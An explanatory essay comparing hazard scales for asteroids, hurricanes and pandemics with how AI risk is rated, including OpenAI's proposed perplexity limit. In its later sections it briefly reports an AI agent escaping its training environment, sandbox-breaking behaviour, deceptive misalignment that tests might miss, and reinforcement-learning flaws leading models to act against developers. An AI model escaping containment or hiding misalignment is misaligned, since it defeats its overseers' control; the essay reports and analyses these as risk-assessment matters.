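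Chesley and colleagues also calculated expected energy, the energy multiplied by the probability. It was 4.9 megatons for XF11 and 0.0022 megatons for SG344. The two asteroids have the same rating on the Torino scale, but they differ by a factor of about 140 relative to the background and about 2,200 in expected energy. All three comparisons use the same probabilities and energies but weigh them differently, so a designer who combines probability and severity also has to choose how to weigh them.

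The Palermo scale suits specialists for other reasons too. It is continuous, so similar cases get similar values, and a computer can apply it to thousands of orbits. Astronomers can also add up the risk from several dates. XF11 had eight potential impacts between 2039 and 2048, and together they raised its value from −0.45 to −0.34. Because the background hazard accumulates over time, collisions far in the future get low values. The large asteroid Eros might have a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, far more than XF11's, but its Palermo value is only −3.9.

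Having two scales caused trouble within a year. In July 2002 the asteroid 2002 NT7 became the first to get a positive Palermo value, which some news organisations presented as a dramatic first. Mulligan and Chapman note in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes* that NT7 was near the boundary between 0 and 1 on the Torino scale, so the public had no reason for concern. CNN switched from one scale to the other within hours, but later coverage remained confusing. New observations ruled out the collision within days.

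Mulligan and Chapman concluded that the public should see one scale and that astronomers should settle their technical arguments in private, as seismologists do over earthquake magnitude. They suggested that astronomers could redefine the Torino level as the Palermo value plus 2.5, rounded to a whole number, with negative results counted as 0. The public would still see a single digit, but XF11 would get level 2 and SG344 level 0, so these two very unequal threats would no longer share a level. Apophis, which Asteroid Day's *LEARN Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* lists at 1.10 on the Palermo scale, would keep its level 4. Astronomers have not adopted the rule, and *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope Mission White Paper I* (2026) still describes the two scales as the most widely used tools for assessing impact risk.

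Benny Peiser, who ran an internet newsletter on asteroid threats, thought neither scale solved the problem. In *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, he argued that the public mainly needs to know how reliable the observations are and how urgent the danger is. A 2 percent chance of impact based on three nights of observations will probably vanish within weeks, but the same chance based on ten years of observations is much more worrying. The rewritten Torino descriptions partly address this with a note to expect a downgrade, but both asteroids would still get the same number.

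### What a combined rating hides

Companies and governments most often combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a colour or score in each cell. The Torino chart is an elaborate risk matrix, and Britain's National Risk Register uses a simpler one.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than one in ten. The other pairs share a cell or colour, or fall in cells whose ranges overlap. A matrix can also give the smaller risk the higher rating.

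A simple version of Cox's argument uses a grid with two rows and two columns. Suppose a firm calls a probability high if it is above 50 percent and a loss high if it is above $500 million. A hazard that is low on both is green, one that is high on both is red, and the others are yellow. A 40 percent chance of losing $350 million is green, and a 10 percent chance of losing $650 million is yellow. But the green hazard has an expected loss of $140 million and the yellow one has an expected loss of $65 million, so a manager who deals with yellow hazards before green ones will start with the smaller risk.

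Both hazards in this example have a probability and a loss in billions of dollars that add up to 0.75. Cox showed that whenever two hazards fit this pattern and one is rated yellow and the other green, the yellow one is the smaller risk, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than following the colours. The problem arises when severe harms are less likely than mild ones, which is true of asteroids, earthquakes and most other hazards. Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements built into them, rather than abandoning them.

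Better spacing removes much of this problem. Suppose each band on both sides of the grid covers a factor of ten, and the score is the sum of the two band numbers. A smaller risk can then outscore a larger one by only one point, and only if the two are within a factor of ten of each other. The bands still hide some differences between risks. Cox's example grid fails so badly partly because it cuts each range in the middle.

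No choice of spacing settles how much weight the worst outcomes should get. A one in a thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of a thousand deaths. A government might reasonably spend more to prevent the first, because a country can recover far more easily from a thousand deaths than from a million, but a single score doesn't show the government which of the two it faces. The Torino scale instead gives very large impacts less weight, which Chesley and colleagues criticise. On their figures, XF11 needed roughly 8 to 40 times as much expected energy to reach level 1 as a much smaller, 71-megaton asteroid did.

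The severity figure can also be a poor measure of harm. *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) notes that both asteroid scales use energy as a stand-in for damage, so an impact near a large city rates the same as an equal impact in an empty desert.

Defenders of combined ratings can answer these objections by saying that a public scale doesn't have to meet specialists' needs. Chesley and colleagues say that the features they dislike in the Torino scale make it more effective for a wide audience. Mulligan and Chapman add that even educated lay people rarely understand two-dimensional graphs. Officials without a combined rating still have to decide whether to worry more about a likely small harm or an unlikely large one, and they will do it in their heads, so nobody can check their method.

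This reply is convincing for the Torino scale, because anyone can look up the probability and energy behind a level, so the coarseness of the number does little harm. It is much less convincing when outsiders see only the published rating, or when nobody has good estimates of likelihood and severity.

### Combined ratings for AI

Several groups have tried to rate AI risks by both probability and severity, and they differ mainly in what they do when the probability is unknown. The scale closest to Torino, in Turchin and Denkenberger's *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, uses six colours, from white to purple, to rate threats to humanity as a whole. If researchers know the probability of a catastrophe over the next 100 years, that probability determines the colour, with adjustments for severity and other factors. If they don't, as with AI, the colour depends on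 how much effort people should put into prevention. Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red, nuclear war and synthetic biology orange, natural pandemics yellow and asteroids green.

They argue that this works because the right level of prevention often depends little on the exact probability. A government might fund the same research programme whether the chance of disaster was 5 or 20 percent. But officials would consult such a scale largely to find out how much prevention is worth paying for, and the rating would simply be the experts' answer to that question. Two experts who disagree about the colour might disagree about the danger, the cost of preventing it, or how much anyone should spend on future generations, and officials couldn't tell which from the colour.

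Caputo and colleagues, the Oxford group, prefer to estimate probabilities wherever possible. In their proposal, a developer would express a system's risk as an X percent chance of Y harm and use that estimate to assign the system to a tier. For instance, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. A company could move a system down a tier by adding safeguards. Each tier would include a margin for measurement error, with larger margins at higher tiers.

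They think this treatment suits cyberattacks best, because companies and governments already record them and because small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. They think the possible outcomes of losing control over AI systems vary too widely for a good estimate of severity. Where numerical estimates aren't workable, they would base tiers on written scenarios, or on capabilities if scenarios aren't workable either. For at least some of the gravest dangers, the proposal would therefore rate capabilities, as companies already do.

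Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. They break a disaster into a chain of smaller failures, estimate the probability of each, and combine them. Nuclear engineers use this method to work out how a reactor core might be damaged and where an extra safeguard would help most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI systems. An assessor lists aspects of a system that could be dangerous, such as its capabilities and knowledge, then traces how each might lead to harm in society. The assessor assigns each path a likelihood band and one of six harm levels, and records the evidence and assumptions. A software workbook combines the results into a report card.

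The bands are wide, often a factor of ten, because Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities would be unjustified. The uncertainty grows with each step in a chain of events. If a disaster needs three steps and the assessor can estimate the probability of each only within a factor of ten, the probability of the whole chain could lie anywhere within a factor of a thousand. Nuclear engineers can narrow the range with records of how often pumps and valves fail. A neural network has no such parts, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge, and it may also fail in new ways. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also favour comparing likelihood with severity, but they warn that for rare or novel catastrophes this may give a very broad range rather than a clear line.

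The method can still be worth using. By writing down each step, an assessor may find that the estimate depends almost entirely on one of them, such as whether a safeguard works against a skilled attacker. The developer can then test that step.

### Asking experts for the probabilities

Few surveys have systematically compared different kinds of AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did so in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by asking experts for probabilities. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study, a survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed every round.

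The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, but each rated only the kinds they knew about. For each kind, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, then assuming that companies and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

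If no new safeguards are added, the experts' average estimate of the chance of causing a catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With new safeguards, it remained above 10 percent for five risks and at least 5 percent for all 24. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
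|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The average severity hides most of the detail in the experts' judgments. Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same average, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities much more likely to cause a catastrophe. They must have expected false information to do more harm short of catastrophe. Averaging the levels treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from minor to substantial, which is the error Stevens warned about. If each level stood for about 100 times the loss of the one below, the expected loss from dangerous capabilities would be roughly two-thirds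 greater than that from false information.

Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem in their data by collecting and publishing the whole spread of probabilities. A reader who cares most about catastrophes can use the last two columns and ignore the first.

Saeri and colleagues' study is better evidence of which risks experts fear most than of whether any of them has a 12 or a 2 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The researchers say that their probabilities summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. People who study AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts are, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Experts who pictured different routes to a catastrophe, or different safeguards, were also estimating slightly different things. The harm scale has a gap as well, between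 "severe", which ends at $10 billion in losses, and "catastrophic", which begins at $100 billion because the researchers raised that threshold after a trial run.

Companies have mostly avoided giving such numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company stated its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, as a combination of severity and probability, and none did. OpenAI came closer than most because it puts rough figures on severe harm, but it doesn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. xAI named more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, also without a probability.

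Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' documents rather than their conduct, and several companies have since revised their policies. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written one down, though it might object, with some justification, that it can't state a tolerance for a risk it can't measure. If it did state a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a thousand deaths, outsiders could argue about whether the limit is right and notice if the company raised it.

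### When the rating is a word

Anthropic states its overall risk ratings in words. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions, as "low rather than very low". Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the company again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low.

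People can understand the same phrase about likelihood very differently. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the report, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964).

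The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, gives its probability words official meanings, so that "very unlikely" means a chance below 10 percent. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested these words on people in 24 countries. Readers consistently took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, so they overestimated the chance of unlikely events. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the official meaning.

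The severity of a harm also affects how people interpret words describing its probability. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people took the same probability phrase to mean a higher chance for a severe event than for a more neutral one. If these results carry over to AI, readers will probably take an "unlikely" catastrophe to be more likely than the writer meant.

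"Low" is harder to interpret than "unlikely" because it describes a risk, which combines probability with severity. A 1 percent chance of rain is low, but few people would say the same of a 1 percent chance of a million deaths if they saw that the expected toll was 10,000. Two readers could therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about whether Anthropic had chosen the right word.

A rating can reflect uncertainty as well as likelihood and severity. Anthropic said it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because uncertainty had grown after companies disclosed incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Readers can tell that the rating got worse, but not whether the estimated chance of harm doubled, rose tenfold, or stayed much the same while Anthropic became less sure of it. This resembles Peiser's complaint about asteroids, since a single label can't show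 both the size of a danger and the quality of the evidence.

Words are also hard to combine. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they justify much less if they all depend on the same assumption, such as that the tests would reveal a deceptive model. A reader can't tell from the labels alone which is the case.

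Outside evaluators use the same vocabulary for other quantities. METR (2026) thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this. That is a judgement about what the model can do and doesn't include how bad any harm would be, so a reader can't treat it as a second opinion on the risk that Anthropic called "low".

Defining "low" as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 over the next year" would give readers far more information than the word alone. They could multiply the probability by whatever harm they think is at stake, and compare the next rating with this one. Anthropic could defend its wording by arguing that a figure such as 0.3 percent would suggest knowledge that nobody has, but a range this wide leaves room for a great deal of uncertainty.

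## What goes wrong when a scale measures only one part of a danger?

The Torino scale combines probability and severity in one number. The Saffir-Simpson scale, which American forecasters use for hurricanes, has five categories based only on wind speed, although water causes most of the deaths.

### From wind and water to wind alone

Herbert Saffir, a structural engineer in Miami, created the scale in 1969 to show how much damage an approaching hurricane could do. Until then forecasters had called hurricanes only major or minor, according to CBS News' *Hurricane Categories Revised to Lessen Confusion*. In the early 1970s Robert Simpson, then director of the National Hurricane Center, added figures for flooding from storm surge, the mound of seawater that a hurricane's winds push ahead of it. The scale also listed the air pressure at the storm's centre, which falls as a storm strengthens.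 Forecasters in the 1970s could measure pressure far more easily than wind, so it helped them choose a category.

| Category | Sustained wind (mph) | Central pressure (millibars) | Storm surge (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 980 or more | 4–5 |
| 2 | 96–110 | 965–979 | 6–8 |
| 3 | 111–130 | 945–964 | 9–12 |
| 4 | 131–155 | 920–944 | 13–18 |
| 5 | Above 155 | Below 920 | Above 18 |

Each row makes sense only if wind and surge rise together, and forecasters once thought they did. According to Scientific American's *Hurricane Communication Is as Complex as the Storms Themselves*, they expected a storm with 20 percent more wind to bring 20 percent more surge. Officials therefore relied on the categories when they drew evacuation zones. Three hurricanes within five years showed how much a storm's surge could differ from the surge listed for its wind speed.

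| Hurricane | Category by wind at landfall | Peak surge | Category by surge on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley, 2004 | 4 | 6 to 7 feet | 2 |
| Katrina, 2005 | 3 | About 28 feet | 5 |
| Ike, 2008 | 2 | 15 to 20 feet | 4 or 5 |

Charley was compact and Ike was very large, so Ike's weaker winds pushed on far more water. Katrina was also large, and it had reached Category 5 over the Gulf of Mexico the day before landfall. Its winds then weakened faster than the water they had piled up could drain away.

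The height of a storm surge depends as much on the shape of the seabed as on the storm. In deep water, some of the water that the wind pushes towards the coast can flow back underneath, but over a shallow shelf it can only go inland. Chris Landsea, who led the revision of the scale at the Hurricane Center, told CBS News that Ike would have produced a surge of only about 8 feet at Daytona Beach, on Florida's deeper Atlantic coast. The storm's forward speed also affects flooding. *The Proudman Resonance Modified* (2026) describes a simulation in which changing that speed alone altered the volume of flooding by about as much as moving the storm up or down one category.

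The Hurricane Center dropped pressure from the scale around 2000, once aircraft could measure the wind directly. In February 2010, NOAA, the agency that runs the Center, removed the surge and flooding figures and renamed the scale the Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale (NOAA, 2010). The wind ranges stayed the same. Engineers and wind scientists helped rewrite the descriptions of damage, which now run from toppled chimneys and snapped branches in Category 1 to total roof failure in Category 5. The Center kept forecasting surge in its written advisories. Since 2009 it had given surge as a height above ground, so that residents could picture the water in their own street.

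Before Hurricane Ike, someone in Galveston who looked up Category 2 on the old scale would have read that the surge would be 6 to 8 feet, less than half of what came. The 2010 revision corrected this error by removing the surge figures, but that helps people only if they know to look for a surge figure elsewhere.

### Do people use the category to decide whether to leave?

Hurricanes directly killed 455 people in the United States between 2013 and 2023, not counting Hurricane Maria in 2017. In *You're gonna need a bigger number* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), Hurricane Center director Mike Brennan said that wind caused fewer than 15 percent of those deaths. Storm surge, flooding and rip tides caused the rest.

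This figure slightly understates the danger of wind. It counts only direct deaths, so it leaves out people who die afterwards from causes such as fumes from the generators they use when wind brings down power lines. Wind might also kill more people if the category didn't already warn them to take shelter from it. But the figure does show that current warnings are failing mostly on the dangers from water.

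It is harder to establish whether the category itself is to blame. Jennifer Collins, who studies hurricanes at the University of South Florida, says people frequently use the category to decide whether to evacuate (Guzzo, *USF professor leads push for hurricane scale to include storm surge*). A doctoral student on her team goes further, saying previous research shows that people mostly decide by the category (WUSF, *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging*, 2025). The team has been surveying residents who went through hurricanes Helene and Milton to find out what influenced them.

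Hurricane Florence reached Category 4 over the open Atlantic in 2018 but had weakened to Category 1 by the time it came ashore in the Carolinas. Forecasters kept stressing surge and rain, but Scientific American describes people tweeting that it was "only a category 2 storm". According to Live Science's *'Now is the time'*, the flooding killed 55 people. The tweets show that some people took comfort from the falling number, but not how many of the 55 would have left if it had stayed at 4.

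Other research suggests that "mostly" is too strong. In 2016, Huang, Lindell and Prater reviewed 49 studies of hurricane evacuation and found that official warnings, living in a mobile home or a risk area, and expecting to be severely affected all consistently predicted who would leave. A storm's category may influence some of these, since an official might order an evacuation partly because of it, but a resident who leaves because an official told them to isn't using the scale.

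Some people on the coast also worry about water more than the categories would lead them to. *Examining the Effects of Objective Hurricane Risks and Community Resilience* (2017) compared counties along the Gulf Coast and found that people thought the risk was higher where the last hurricane had a higher surge. If anything, they underestimated wind. The study measured perceptions, not evacuations, but it suggests that the category misleads people most where they have no memory of a flood.

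### A combined scale, a sixth category or separate warnings

In 2021, Collins and colleagues in Florida and Amsterdam proposed a replacement, the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale. It rates wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5 and then gives the storm an overall category. That category is never lower than the highest of the three ratings, according to the Florida radio station WLRN (2025). If two hazards tie for the highest rating at 3 or 4, the overall category is one level above that rating.

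Rating a storm by its worst hazard prevents milder hazards from masking it, as they could in an average. A storm with Category 1 wind, Category 4 surge and Category 1 rain averages 2, which would reassure people who are about to be flooded. The Weather Network's *Study urges forecasters to adopt new hurricane intensity scale* gives the example of a storm with winds of 154 kilometres an hour, a surge of 3 metres and 600 millimetres of rain. Its wind barely qualifies for Category 2, but the storm would be Category 4 on the combined scale. The University of South Florida says that Florence would have remained a major hurricane (Category 3 or above), which follows from the scale's rules. It also says that this would have saved lives, which is a guess.

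Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues tested the combined scale in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, published in August 2025. They randomly assigned about 4,000 residents of hurricane-prone coastal states to read warnings about imaginary storms that used either the wind scale or the combined one, as text alone or with a graphic. People who saw the combined scale were much better at naming a storm's main hazard. WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* reports that they answered 3.7 of 10 quiz questions correctly on average, compared with 1.3 for people who saw the wind scale.

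They also said they were more likely to evacuate when surge or rain put the combined category at least two levels above the wind category. People who identified the main hazard were more likely to choose a suitable precaution, such as sandbags for a flood. However, the combined scale's overall effect on plans for flood precautions did not meet the researchers' strict statistical standard, so *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* calls that result inconclusive.

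This is good evidence that information about water changes what people intend to do, though saying you would leave in an imaginary storm is easier than leaving in a real one. It is weaker evidence for merging the hazards into one number, because the combined scale also comes with a rating for each hazard, and those ratings may account for most of the effect. Researchers could test this by showing a third group the three ratings without the overall category. A score of 3.7 out of 10 is also low.

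The year before, in *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, Wehner and Kossin (2024) had considered a different change. They looked at adding a Category 6 for winds above about 192 miles an hour, because Category 5 has no upper limit and the strongest storms are getting stronger as the climate warms. Five storms had passed that speed since 2013. The purpose was to communicate climate change, and Wehner told the Los Angeles Times that the scale is "not all that good" for warning people of an approaching storm. For such warnings, a Category 6 based only on wind would add detail to the one part of the danger that the scale already covers, and Ike would still be rated Category 2.

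Collins sees no need for a sixth wind category either, but the combined scale has its own Category 6, which Collins told FOX Weather means "an extreme risk from multiple hazards" (*Researcher proposes new hurricane scale to better communicate storm risks*). If both proposals were adopted, "Category 6" would mean two different things.

The Hurricane Center wants neither. Brennan says the Center is trying "to not emphasize the scale very much", and it instead issues separate watches and warnings for storm surge, with maps of where the water could go. Emergency managers now base evacuation zones on surge. The strongest argument for this approach is that the danger in a single hurricane depends on where people are. People on a barrier island may face 12 feet of seawater while people 50 miles inland face only wind and rain, so a Category 4 rating for the whole storm overstates the danger inland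 or obscures the cause of the danger on the island. The two groups also need to act differently, because people can usually shelter from wind in a sturdy building but have to get away from a surge.

The weakness of separate warnings is that people hear the wind category first. Forecasters know the wind speed as soon as a hurricane forms, often days before they can say where the surge will be. People tend to stick with the first figure they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. According to an article in Scientific American, a combined scale would probably not fix this, because if forecasters introduced the combined rating only near landfall, people would already have anchored on the wind.

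On balance, the Center's approach is better for telling people what to do. Collins has the stronger argument about headlines, because reporters will go on giving a category whether or not the Center emphasises it, and a category based on the worst hazard would mislead less than one based on wind. The two approaches could coexist, as supporters of the combined scale suggest, though NOAA isn't currently considering a change. Nobody seems to have tested the combined scale against the Center's practice of giving a wind category together with a local surge warning.

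### The pandemic scale that left out severity

The World Health Organization (WHO) also had a scale that measured only one part of a danger, and in 2009 this led people to expect too much harm instead of too little. Its pandemic plan had six phases based on how far a new influenza virus had spread. Phase 5 meant sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, the highest, meant that there were also such outbreaks in at least one country in another region. Neither definition included how ill the virus made people.

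In spring 2009, a new H1N1 virus, soon called swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared phase 6. She said in the same statement that the pandemic would probably be moderately severe, at least in its early days. But governments had written many of their plans with bird flu in mind, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Some had also signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so a measure of spread triggered spending they had planned for a much deadlier disease.

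Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. Researchers later estimated that about 284,000 people died in the first year, which is comparable to an ordinary year of seasonal flu, though far more of the victims were under 65. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. Until May 2009, a page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and the critics saw the removal of that phrase as a loosening of the definition. WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of the formal definition. That was true, but it did not help people who had learned what a pandemic was from the website.

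WHO had reason to track spread, because doctors can confirm within days that a virus has reached a new country but need much longer to learn how deadly it is. The first patients they test are usually the sickest. If 100 people have died among 5,000 confirmed cases, the death rate looks like 2 percent, but if another 495,000 people caught the virus and stayed at home, the true rate is 0.02 percent. A phase based on severity could have relied on a death rate that was wrong by a factor of a hundred in the weeks when governments most needed guidance.

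An independent committee that reviewed the response reported in 2011 that it had found no wrongdoing, but it criticised WHO for needlessly complex phases and for lacking a consistent way to describe severity. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones, called interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. Countries now base their actions on their own risk assessments, so a global phase is no longer the signal to act. WHO also developed a separate assessment of severity, which covers how easily the virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people, and how much strain it puts on health services and society.

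American health officials also moved from one measure to two. In 2007 they introduced a pandemic index with five categories, modelled on the hurricane scale and based on the share of patients who die. In 2014 they replaced it with a chart that has one axis for how easily a virus spreads and another for how ill it makes people.

### What one AI rating leaves out

AI companies already rate each domain of dangerous capability separately, much as forecasters now do with wind and storm surge. These ratings can mislead when people pass on one as if it covered the whole model. A headline that a new model has "stayed below the danger level" might refer only to biology. Readers could still conclude that the model is safe overall, just as people took Hurricane Florence's falling category to mean that the whole storm was becoming less dangerous.

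A company that wanted a single public rating could borrow the rule behind the combined storm scale and give the model's highest level in any domain, naming the domain, as in "High, for cybersecurity". An average across domains would hide the most dangerous one. But even the highest level would miss dangers that combine. Heavy rain does more damage when a storm surge stops rivers from draining. Similarly, someone trying to make a biological weapon might need to trick a laboratory supplier as well as follow a protocol. A model just below the threshold in both biology and deception could help with the whole plan more than either rating suggests.

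Capability levels also leave out who can use the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a typical test in which novices attempt simulated steps towards a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. If 5 percent succeed without it and 15 percent with it, the result is 10 percentage points whether the developer plans to offer the model to 200 vetted scientists or to let anyone download it. A hurricane's category doesn't depend on its distance from land either, but forecasters publish its position and track with the category. An AI rating similarly needs to be published with a statement of who has access to the model and on what terms.

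A scale that only counted a model's customers would miss incidents the model can cause before anyone outside the company uses it. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, with access to the company's own code and computers. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it.

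### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would apply across domains. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea on 22 November, and eight days later the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, built on it in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggest perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

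Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. Developers first train a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. At each point the model gives every possible token a probability, and a good model gives a high probability to the one that actually comes next. For a passage of N tokens,

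loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the tokens of a two-token passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Each figure determines the other, so people use loss and perplexity almost interchangeably.

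Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this process and that other techniques mainly harness it. New capabilities have tended to appear as loss falls. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and says that nobody knows what they will be. Pachocki also expects such models to be harder to check for dangerous behaviour. Under the proposal, companies would therefore commit not to cross a common limit until they reached a specific monitoring milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading models' written reasoning.

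The measure has two advantages. Models soon get nearly full marks on most tests, but loss keeps falling, so it can track progress for years. It is also a better measure than training computation, which the European Union's AI Act uses, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

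Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but objects that loss does not reflect the second stage of training. This stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. Kaplan compares four OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

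| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that the size of the index's steps depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 have no fixed meaning. But Kaplan's argument depends only on the order of the scores, and few people would dispute that o3 was more capable than GPT-4o.

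Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. The hurricane category has the same defect because it measures only wind. A Category 4 storm will bring dangerous wind, but a Category 1 storm may still bring a deadly flood. A safety limit has to work as an upper bound, because it is meant to assure people that anything below it is acceptable.

A scale that measures only one part of a danger can miss much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all the progress between them came after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.2, so a limit would restrain OpenAI more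 now.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the frontier of such models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the frontier gained 15 points a year, models under the limit would still gain about 8. Ivanov cautions that the result may not transfer to the leading companies' private models. The data also come from a period without such a limit. Under a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might produce larger gains or run into diminishing returns.

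Comparing companies is difficult too, because loss is an average per token and, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1.17 per word. One uses 1.3 tokens per word and gets a loss of 0.90, while the other uses 1.6 and gets 0.73. The second looks far closer to the limit, although neither is better. An outside body could probably fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

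Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never uses the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing one. Its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but could miss a subtler one or disagree with the company about whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

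AI companies respond to what others measure, whereas a hurricane behaves the same whether or not its category accounts for storm surge. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, describes the fear that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan sees a greater risk there that models will learn to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. If companies did shift this way, a partial limit could make the unmeasured part of the danger worse.

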